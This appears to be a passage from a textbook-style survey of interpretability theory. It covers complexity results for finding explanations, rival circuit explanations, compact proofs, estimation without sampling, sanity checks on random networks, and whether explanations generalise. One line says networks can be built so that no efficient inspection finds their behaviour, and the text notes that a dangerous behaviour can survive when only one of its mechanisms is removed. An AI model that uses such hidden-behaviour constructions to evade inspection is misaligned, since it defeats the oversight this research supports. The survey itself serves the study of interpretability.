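Even a description of a few pages can be useless to a person. The network that learned addition modulo 113 came from a program that listed the sums, set the starting weights from a random seed and ran the training. Anyone who runs that program again with the same seed and the same arithmetic gets exactly the same network, so the program is a perfectly faithful description of it. Yet someone could read every line without discovering that the network adds numbers by combining waves. (For most networks this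 kind of description isn't even short, because it has to include the training data. The MNIST training images take about 376 million bits, roughly 150 times as many as the digit network's weights.)

The explanation in terms of waves is also short, and anyone who remembers school trigonometry can follow it. But it isn't exact, and Nanda and colleagues had to find it by studying the network. None of these theorems shows how hard such an explanation is to find.

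## Whether finding an explanation takes too much computation

Nanda and colleagues found the waves in a network so small that they could check every possible input. For a larger network, a short and accurate explanation might exist but take too long to find. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

A problem is in the class P if some program solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size. For a problem in NP, a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, and for a problem in coNP, it can check a proposed counterexample that quickly. Σ₂ᵖ includes harder questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever else happens?", and #P contains problems that involve counting solutions. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. Most computer scientists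 believe, though nobody has proved, that no program is fast on every case of a problem that is complete for NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ or #P.

### Checking which features fix an answer

Suppose a lender's network has three yes-or-no inputs: whether an applicant has a job (x₁), rents her home (x₂) and has savings (x₃). It has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₃ − x₂)

The network approves the loan if h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. Unit h₁ is on only for renters with a job, and unit h₂ is on only for non-renters with savings.

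An applicant who rents and has both a job and savings gets a loan, and she asks which of these facts would have been enough to guarantee it. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the same answer whatever values the other features take. Each way of filling in the other features is called a completion.

Her job alone has four completions. Three lead to approval, but the network rejects an applicant with a job who neither rents nor has savings, so the job isn't a sufficient reason. Her job and savings together have two completions. The network approves both, because h₁ is on if she rents and h₂ is on if she doesn't, so the job and savings are a sufficient reason. No single feature is enough, so the smallest sufficient reasons have two features.

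Someone who looked only at this applicant's activations would have missed one of them. Her savings seemed irrelevant because the unit that uses them was off, and they matter only in a completion that didn't happen.

Each binary feature left free doubles the number of completions. Suppose the digit network that recognises 7s by a scanner smudge takes only black or white pixels as input, and the smudge covers 12 of them. Proving that the smudge guarantees the answer "7" then requires ruling out exceptions among 2⁷⁷² completions, or about 10²³². Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, because there are about 10²⁶ sets of 12 pixels to consider. A clever program wouldn't need to run the network on every completion, but no known method is fast for every network.

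### Ranking models by how hard they are to explain

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared models by the difficulty of such questions. They proved the following for models with yes-or-no inputs:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the answer? | P | P | coNP-complete |
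| Can changing at most k features reverse the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do any k features guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions get a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In a linear model, the worst completion is easy to find because one can separately set each free feature to whichever value lowers the score most. In a network, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, as the effect of savings depends on whether someone rents. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLU units can reproduce any logical circuit, so a fast method for checking sufficient reasons in every network would also solve a very general class of logic problems.

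Neither decision trees nor linear models are simpler overall. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree, although reading off the path from the root to the answer gives a longer one. Counting completions exactly is hard for a linear model, but a fast program can approximate the count. Barceló and colleagues show that such an approximation is probably impossible for neural networks in general. They also found some evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain, but it depends on an additional unproved assumption and compares, for example, networks with 6 layers to networks with 36. They claim only that defining interpretability by how hard explanations are to compute mostly agrees with what people already believed, not that it is the right definition.

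Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that combining just two linear models can make it hard to check a sufficient reason. Suppose one model accepts a selection from a list of numbers if it adds up to at least 100, the other accepts it if it adds up to at most 100, and the pair accepts it only when both models do. Deciding whether the pair accepts any completion then means deciding whether some of the numbers add up to exactly 100, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

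Explanations are easier to compute for trees. With k trees of m leaves each, most of the questions take roughly m^k steps to answer. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, while 100 trees with 8 leaves each give about 10⁹⁰. The paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones when people need explanations. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still hard, as it is for one tree.

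Many people would accept a reason that makes the answer nearly certain. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) explain in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this looser standard doesn't make explanations of single decisions easy to find. Fixing more features can make the answer less certain. In the lender's network, 75% of the completions of "has savings" get approved. If we also fix that the applicant rents, this falls to 50%, because approval then depends only on her job. A method that removes features one at a time can therefore stop with more features than necessary, because removing any one of them fails even though removing two would work.

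This problem disappears when the question is about all applicants on average. Two applicants picked at random from the eight possible ones, but required to match on savings, get the same decision 62.5% of the time. If they also match on renting, this rises to 75%, and in general matching on more features never lowers the average. Removing features one at a time therefore works, and on a fixed dataset it takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly. The same task for a single decision remains NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles. So a bank could efficiently find a set of features that mostly determines decisions across its past applicants, with no feature it could drop, but a rejected applicant wants an explanation of their own decision.

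### Finding circuits

Circuit analysis has similar difficulties. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied networks like the digit reader, treating each neuron as a separate part. In the table, "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP, and "coNP-hard" means the same for coNP.

| Question | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
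|---|---|---|
| Do any k neurons reproduce the answer on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying k neurons' activity from another input carry over its answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do any k neurons include part of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the answer survive removing any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

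The difficulty remains even for shallow networks. For the first four questions, unless standard assumptions are wrong, no fast approximation method can guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of the best one, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms, even if the method is allowed to fail occasionally. These results don't address weaker guarantees, such as a result at most twice the minimum size.

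Some useful questions take little computation to answer. A program can find neurons that respond strongly to every input in one list and weakly to every input in another, which is close to what people do when they look for a "Colorado" neuron. It can also check whether the network's answer stays the same when any combination of neurons in a small set is removed, since ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets.

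Adolfi and colleagues also propose settling for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the answer on its own and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons in some fixed order. Keeping all of them gives the right answer and keeping none does not, so if they are dropped in order, at some point dropping one more breaks the behaviour. A program can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

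Testing neurons one at a time can also make a circuit seem as small as possible when it isn't. For example, suppose a circuit has three parts and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. One part copies an input x₂ and the other two both copy x₁, so the copies of x₁ cancel and the output equals x₂. Removing any one part changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. This example is adapted from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*.

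Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some disappointing results. A popular automated method removes components one at a time, when doing so has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why the circuits it finds are often larger than necessary and stop matching the network on other inputs.

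### Worst cases and trained networks

These results are about the hardest cases. The proofs use networks that encode logic puzzles, whereas practical networks are trained for tasks such as reading digits. Training is an encouraging precedent because it is also hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a theorem of Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units can fit a given set of examples. People nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, because the cases they meet in practice are much easier.

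The precedent is weaker than it looks, because people can tell when training has failed. The loss stays high, or the network does badly on a test set. But there may be no quick way to notice that a program has proposed a sufficient reason that is wrong for one completion in a billion. Claims about particular inputs are easier to check, since anyone can run the proposed circuit on those inputs and compare its outputs with the network's.

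Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often disagree with one another and find unfaithful circuits. These problems could have causes other than computational hardness, such as a poor choice of what to put in place of the removed neurons. At least one trained network, the modular addition network, had structure that people could exploit, but it had only 512 neurons and the researchers recognised the trigonometry.

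Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a network with behaviour that no efficient inspection will find. We therefore can't assume that every network has structure that helps us find an explanation.

Engineers also routinely solve large NP-complete problems with programs called solvers, which are fast on many practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues point out that questions about particular inputs are often in NP and so suit these programs. Hadad and colleagues used a related kind of program, a neural network verifier, to find circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the full network's for every input in a small region around each example. They place a copy of the circuit beside the network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to check that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount.

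On a small MNIST network, ordinary testing on samples took 0.3 seconds and found circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19% of them stayed close to the network throughout the region. The verified method took about ten minutes and found circuits of about 16 neurons, all of which stayed close throughout. On CIFAR-10, the verified method took about 50 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for testing on samples. The guarantee therefore required thousands of times more computation but hardly any extra neurons. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

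### Compact proofs

Understanding a network can save computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this saving to measure how good an explanation is. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention block and no MLP block, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy and all worked in much the same way. The attention block gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as it gives a number smaller by one, then copies the numbers to the output in those proportions, so the network's answer is usually the largest.

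The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. Running the network on every input would prove this without using any knowledge of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the right answer beats each wrong number separately, it also beats any mixture of them, so they only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

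| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first step is a very good trade because it reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The next step reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Some of the other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing, with limits as low as 0.0003%.

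The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each able to change a score by 1 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. This gap grows much larger over several steps of a calculation. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the weight tables involved in attention separately, the proven limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

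Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the network fitted the explanation more closely. Compact proofs are therefore a demanding test of faithfulness, because it isn't enough for an explanation to sound plausible or to work on a convenient sample. But the method has worked only on toy networks, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into how the networks work.

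### Estimates without sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, now aims for estimates instead of proofs. Its researchers treat errors as unrelated unless they know of a connection, so they would estimate that those 100 effects total about 10. They call an account of a network that supports such estimates a heuristic explanation.

The Alignment Research Center judges its methods by whether they beat random sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, describes the center's conjecture that if sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. The center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with an event that happens only if three independent conditions all hold. If each has a probability of about one in a million, sampling would need around 10¹⁸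 inputs to see the event. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million inputs.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) met this standard for untrained networks with random weights. They estimate a network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution. For a single unit that computes ReLU(z), where z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by averaging the unit's output over 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

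In a wide network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so the total also roughly follows a bell curve. Without running the network on any input, the method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, each unit's average activity and how the activities of different units vary together. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order cumulants, numbers that describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve.

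For a network with n units per layer and a small target error ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers and for units that apply a polynomial instead of ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling, but it often took longer to run because the researchers hadn't optimised it for their hardware.

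The method did even better on rare events, which matter most for safety. A million samples provide little information about an event with a probability of one in 100 million. With a similar amount of computation, the method sometimes estimated probabilities that low to within 30%.

A random network hasn't learned anything, however, so this success doesn't show that the method can explain what training produces. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, and ARC expects the remaining step to be much harder. In a trained network, a few departures from the bell curve can matter a great deal, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track. The researchers hope to supply this information as "advice" that they update after every training step. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*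 lists what the programme still needs, including tools for identifying new structure as training adds it.

If they succeed, they could avoid much of the difficulty that Adolfi and colleagues describe in searching a finished network, because the explanation would be built up during training. It would also rest partly on how training produced the network, which sceptics say post-hoc tools leave out. But a person might not be able to read it, since it would be judged by whether it gives good estimates. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet".

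## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Two searches for an explanation of a network might start in different places and find different explanations that both pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence fits only one value. Weighing two parcels together, however many times, won't reveal how heavy each one is, but also weighing one of them alone will. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence rules out every other explanation.

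### Two circuits for exclusive-or

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. Suppose a network computes it with four hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network answers 1 if the score h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is at least 1.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
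| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher sets h₃ and h₄ to zero and finds that the network still gets every answer right. She concludes that it detects whether the inputs differ. Her colleague sets h₁ and h₂ to zero instead and also gets every answer right. He concludes that the network counts the inputs that are on and makes a correction when both are. Both circuits reproduce the network's behaviour exactly, and each fails if any of its units is removed. They are also the same size, so choosing the simpler one doesn't settle which is correct.

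The network does both things and adds the results, as a different experiment shows. When both inputs are 0, forcing h₁ to 1 changes the answer to 1, but the counting explanation leaves out h₁ and so predicts no change. Forcing h₃ to 1 has the same effect, which contradicts the difference explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a similar case and proves that adding experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, though, a second pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments would reveal it.

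### Counting the explanations of small networks

Trained networks often have many rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They checked every possible circuit in it and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to each unit, based on which of its activations they counted as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.4 or 0.5 when one is on, and 0.9 when both are. It acts as an "or" gate if the dividing line is at 0.3 and as an "and" gate if it is at 0.7. The gates also had to fit together into a working calculation. The circuits had 45,543 interpretations that met this requirement, an average of about 536 each.

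Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. They tried two of 56 ways to build XOR from simpler gates and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly.

Among networks for which at least one explanation was found, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that classified handwritten 0s and 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

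These counts exaggerate the disagreement. In the four-unit example, six of the 16 possible sets of hidden units get every answer right, but four of the six just add units to the difference circuit or the counting circuit. Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, a difference many users wouldn't mind. But some of the explanations do propose different algorithms, and choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow them to one.

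### Matching a network to an algorithm

Copying activity from a network's run on one input into its run on another gives stronger evidence than removing parts of the network. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test. A researcher pairs parts of the network with variables in an algorithm, makes the same change to both, and checks whether their outputs still agree.

In one standard task, the input is four objects, and the answer is yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. A natural algorithm works out "left pair matches" and "right pair matches", then compares them. For A, A, B, C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no. If a researcher replaces the algorithm's value for "left pair matches" with the value from an input where the left pair differs, the algorithm's answer becomes yes. The researcher then copies the corresponding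 activity between the same two inputs in the network, whose answer should also switch to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Anthropic's exchange of "spider" and "ant" was a similar test.

The researcher also has to decide how the network's activity stores the variable. An alignment map rewrites a layer's activations as another list of the same length, so that the researcher can change some entries and translate the result back into activations. The map can be as simple as a rotation, or it can itself be a neural network.

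*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map from a network's activity to an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task without error can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough units. The map can act as a lookup table. It recognises the input from the layer's activity, works out the value of the algorithm's variable, and stores that value as one entry in a list. After the researcher changes the entry, the map translates the list back into activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Because the map itself can carry out the algorithm, a perfect match is no evidence of how the network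 solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether language models could name the person who receives an object. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the recipient must be Juana. The researchers used neural networks to map the models' internal activations to a simple algorithm for this task. The algorithm matched models with random weights perfectly, even though those models could not do the task at all.

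One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task. The restriction makes sense if models store causal variables linearly, as many interpretability tools assume. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. This gives the restriction some support, but researchers mostly use linear tools, which would tend to miss non-linear cases.

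Testing the map on unfamiliar cases requires no such assumption. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names the maps had not been trained on, accuracy was low. The maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so a test using only familiar names would not have revealed this failure.

### Explanations of untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a tool that finds an impressive explanation of it needs checking. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and five co-authors randomised a network's weights and found that its saliency maps could still look plausible.

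Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. Another language model described what activated each dictionary item, then used its description to judge which highlighted words had actually activated the item. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions.

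The descriptions of the random models may have been true. A random network still tends to respond similarly each time it receives the same word, so an item might really respond to "Tuesday". When Heap and colleagues gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found that items from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while items from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A description could fit an item, and so score well, without describing anything the model had learned.

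Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing a model's behaviour. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This limit is looser than it sounds, because a direction that meets it can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned feature, whereas two random directions in the model they used typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

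Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They generated activity from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and checked how many the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

### Treating explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for how many would succeed by chance.

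*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state in advance which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They would then report how much it varies with the data and the method, and compare it with explanations of networks that lack the mechanism. If they can't tell from the evidence which of several explanations is correct, they would report all of them. Someone who had only removed units from the XOR network would report that either circuit is enough.

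To make the comparison, researchers apply the same tool to B randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper used 100 random networks to test probes that read whether a film review was positive from the activity of BERT, an older language model. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT at any layer. The words themselves carry information about whether a review is positive, and some of it remained after passing through random layers. In a test on parts of speech, probes on BERT's middle layers did beat those on the random networks, so the method can also confirm that training added something.

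An explanation that passes a comparison with random networks may still not be unique, since the difference circuit and the counting circuit would probably both pass. The comparison protects against finding a mechanism where none exists, but richer experiments are needed to distinguish two mechanisms that are both present.

### Several models of one dataset

Several models can also be equally accurate on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Suppose one network has only the units h₁ and h₂ and another has only h₃ and h₄. Each has a single circuit, so it is clear how each one works. But both compute XOR perfectly, so the four examples of XOR don't determine which network training on them will produce.

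Two lenders might use models that each misclassify 100 of the same 1,000 applicants. If one model relies on income and the other on savings, they could disagree on up to 200 applicants. A rejected applicant could not learn from a perfect explanation of the first model whether an equally accurate model would have accepted her, or whether income really determines who repays.

Rudin's case for interpretable models rests partly on the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. A simple formula can remove most doubt about how one model works, but it doesn't show that the data required that model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose final scores are an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts and a remainder. The model's design fixes how that sum is divided,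 but an ordinary transformer still computes how active each concept is, and that computation could have several explanations.

### Whether different networks converge

The Rashomon effect would matter less if training on enough data always led to similar networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when they have different designs and are trained for different purposes on different kinds of data. For example, a vision model's activity for photographs increasingly resembles a language model's activity for their captions. If the hypothesis is right, features that researchers find in one model are more likely to exist in others.

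*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the evidence that larger models are more alike came from a flaw in the measurements. Many measures compare the overall arrangement of the data in two networks. Even for unrelated networks, these measures give scores that rise roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of units and n is the number of inputs. Larger models therefore look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

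Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the pairs, so that each photograph went with the wrong caption, and counting only similarity above the level this produced. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for measures of overall arrangement. It survived for a measure of local neighbourhoods, although the distances between neighbours did not converge. This measure is the overlap between the sets of k inputs that each network places closest to a given input. If two networks share four of the ten closest neighbours of a photograph of a dog, the overlap is 0.4. The overlap expected by chance among n inputs is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, however wide the networks are.

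*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure considered only which inputs are neighbours, while the overall measures also depended on distances. The paper therefore adds an overall measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each network, then counts how many links the two networks share. This overlap also increased with the models' capability after correction. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to agree, and likewise when the distances between neighbours had to agree.

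Different networks' representations seem to match increasingly in which things are related, but much less in how far apart those things are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. The similarity is encouraging but limited evidence for interpretability, because two networks that both place wolves near dogs may use that fact in different calculations. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee even this much similarity, since the difference circuit has identical activity for inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1, while the counting circuit has identical activity for 1, 0 and 0, 1.

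### When rival explanations matter

Having several explanations is often harmless. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Explanations at different levels of detail don't compete either. If one researcher says that a network adds numbers by combining waves and another lists what each neuron contributes, both can be right.

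Suppose the digit network has two separate groups of units that detect the scanner smudge, and either group is enough to produce the answer "7". One researcher finds the first group and another finds the second. The difference doesn't matter to a bank deciding whether to use the network, because under either explanation the network relies on the smudge. But an engineer who tries to repair the network by deleting the first group will fail, because the second will still respond to the smudge. The same problem would arise if someone tried to remove a dangerous behaviour from a language model after finding only one of the mechanisms behind it.

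Whether it matters that a network has several correct explanations therefore depends on how people plan to use the explanation, and they can test for the rival explanations that would affect those plans. The engineer can delete the first group and check whether the network still responds to smudges. Nanda and colleagues ran this kind of test when they ablated parts of the modular addition network. Removing any one of its five waves hurt performance, which is evidence that the network had no complete backup ready to take over.

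Differences that matter only later are harder to guard against. The difference circuit and the counting circuit give the same output whenever the inputs are 0s and 1s. But if both inputs are 0.5, the difference circuit outputs 0, while the counting circuit and the full network output 1. A researcher who had settled on the difference circuit would have predicted the wrong output.

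## Whether an explanation holds on untested inputs

The difference circuit gave the right answer for every combination of 0s and 1s but failed at 0.5. For a large network, nobody can test even all the ordinary inputs. People check an explanation on a finite sample and then trust it on other inputs, as they do with the network itself, so explanations can also fail to generalise.

### How many tests an explanation needs

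Suppose an explanation makes a prediction for each input, and let p be the share of inputs from some source on which the prediction is wrong. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that 95% confidence still allows:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that the explanation fails on less than about 0.1% of inputs. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, that limit rises to about 0.16%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

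The tests have to be independent. If failures depend on the topic, 3,000 rewordings of ten prompts may provide little more evidence than ten tests. The researcher also has to choose the explanation before running the tests. An explanation that fails on 0.1% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so if she tries 100 such explanations, about five will pass. To be 95% confident in whichever one passes, she would need about 7,600 tests.

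The limit also applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. Suppose one in 10,000 of a bank's images is a photograph and the rest are scans, and an explanation of its digit reader is wrong about every photograph. A sample of 3,000 images has a 74% chance of containing no photographs. If the bank then releases a phone app and half its images become photographs, the explanation's failure rate rises from 0.01% to 50%.

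If several explanations all fit one kind of input, more tests on that kind can't distinguish between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that such explanations can disagree by any amount on new kinds of input.

### How local explanations generalise

Some methods learn their explanations from data, so learning theory applies to them directly. A local explanation is a simple function, usually a linear one, that approximates a network near one input. The popular method LIME fits this function to artificial points that it generates near the input and runs through the network, so a user can always generate more points. Newer methods such as MAPLE fit every explanation to one finite set of real examples, weighting examples near the input more heavily. Using real examples keeps the explanations close to realistic data, but the explanations can also overfit those examples.

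Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, proved a limit on how badly this can go wrong. They take an explanation made for one input, use it to predict the network's output at a nearby input, and square the error. For m examples, with high probability,

average error on new inputs ≤ average error on the examples + constant × ρ × Rad(G) × ln m

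Rad(G) is the Rademacher complexity of the simple functions used as explanations, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the explanations' neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all cover the same area and √m if none overlap.

With 10,000 examples and completely overlapping neighbourhoods, the last term is proportional to 1/100, ignoring the logarithm. If each neighbourhood covers 1% of the data, ρ is about 10 and the term is ten times as large, as if each explanation were fitted to only 100 examples. With no overlap, ρ is 100 and adding examples doesn't shrink the term.

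Wide neighbourhoods therefore help explanations hold on new inputs, but a linear function fits a complicated network badly over a wide area. In experiments on small tabular datasets, the researchers found widths at which ρ grew only as about m^0.2 and the explanations still fitted reasonably well. At that rate, ten times as much data would halve the last term. Widening the neighbourhoods always raised the error on the examples, but over some ranges it lowered the error on new inputs.

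The proof uses uniform convergence, which Nagarajan and Kolter showed can fail for deep networks. It works here because the network is already fixed and the bound only has to cover simple explanations of it. If the network had also been trained on the same examples, the bound would need another term for the complexity of the network's class. The guarantee is also an average, so one loan applicant could still receive a poor explanation. In a plain-language account with the same title, Nagarajan and Li (2021) add that the bounds become prohibitively large for high-dimensional data such as images, where realistic neighbourhoods hardly overlap.

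A related theorem in the same paper bounds the network's own error on new data. The bound depends partly on how well local explanations with wide neighbourhoods fit the network, so a network that is easier to explain in this sense has a better guarantee of generalising.

### Simplified networks and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's internal parts before studying them, for example by keeping only the few directions that account for most of the variation in its activity. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of input in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023).

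They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict each closing bracket, which has to match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The networks seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position and then find an earlier opening bracket at the right depth.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the numbers that the second layer uses to compute attention, keeping only the strongest directions calculated from 1,000 training sequences. With just four directions, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. On sequences with deeper nesting than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with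 eight directions made similar mistakes overall but did badly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

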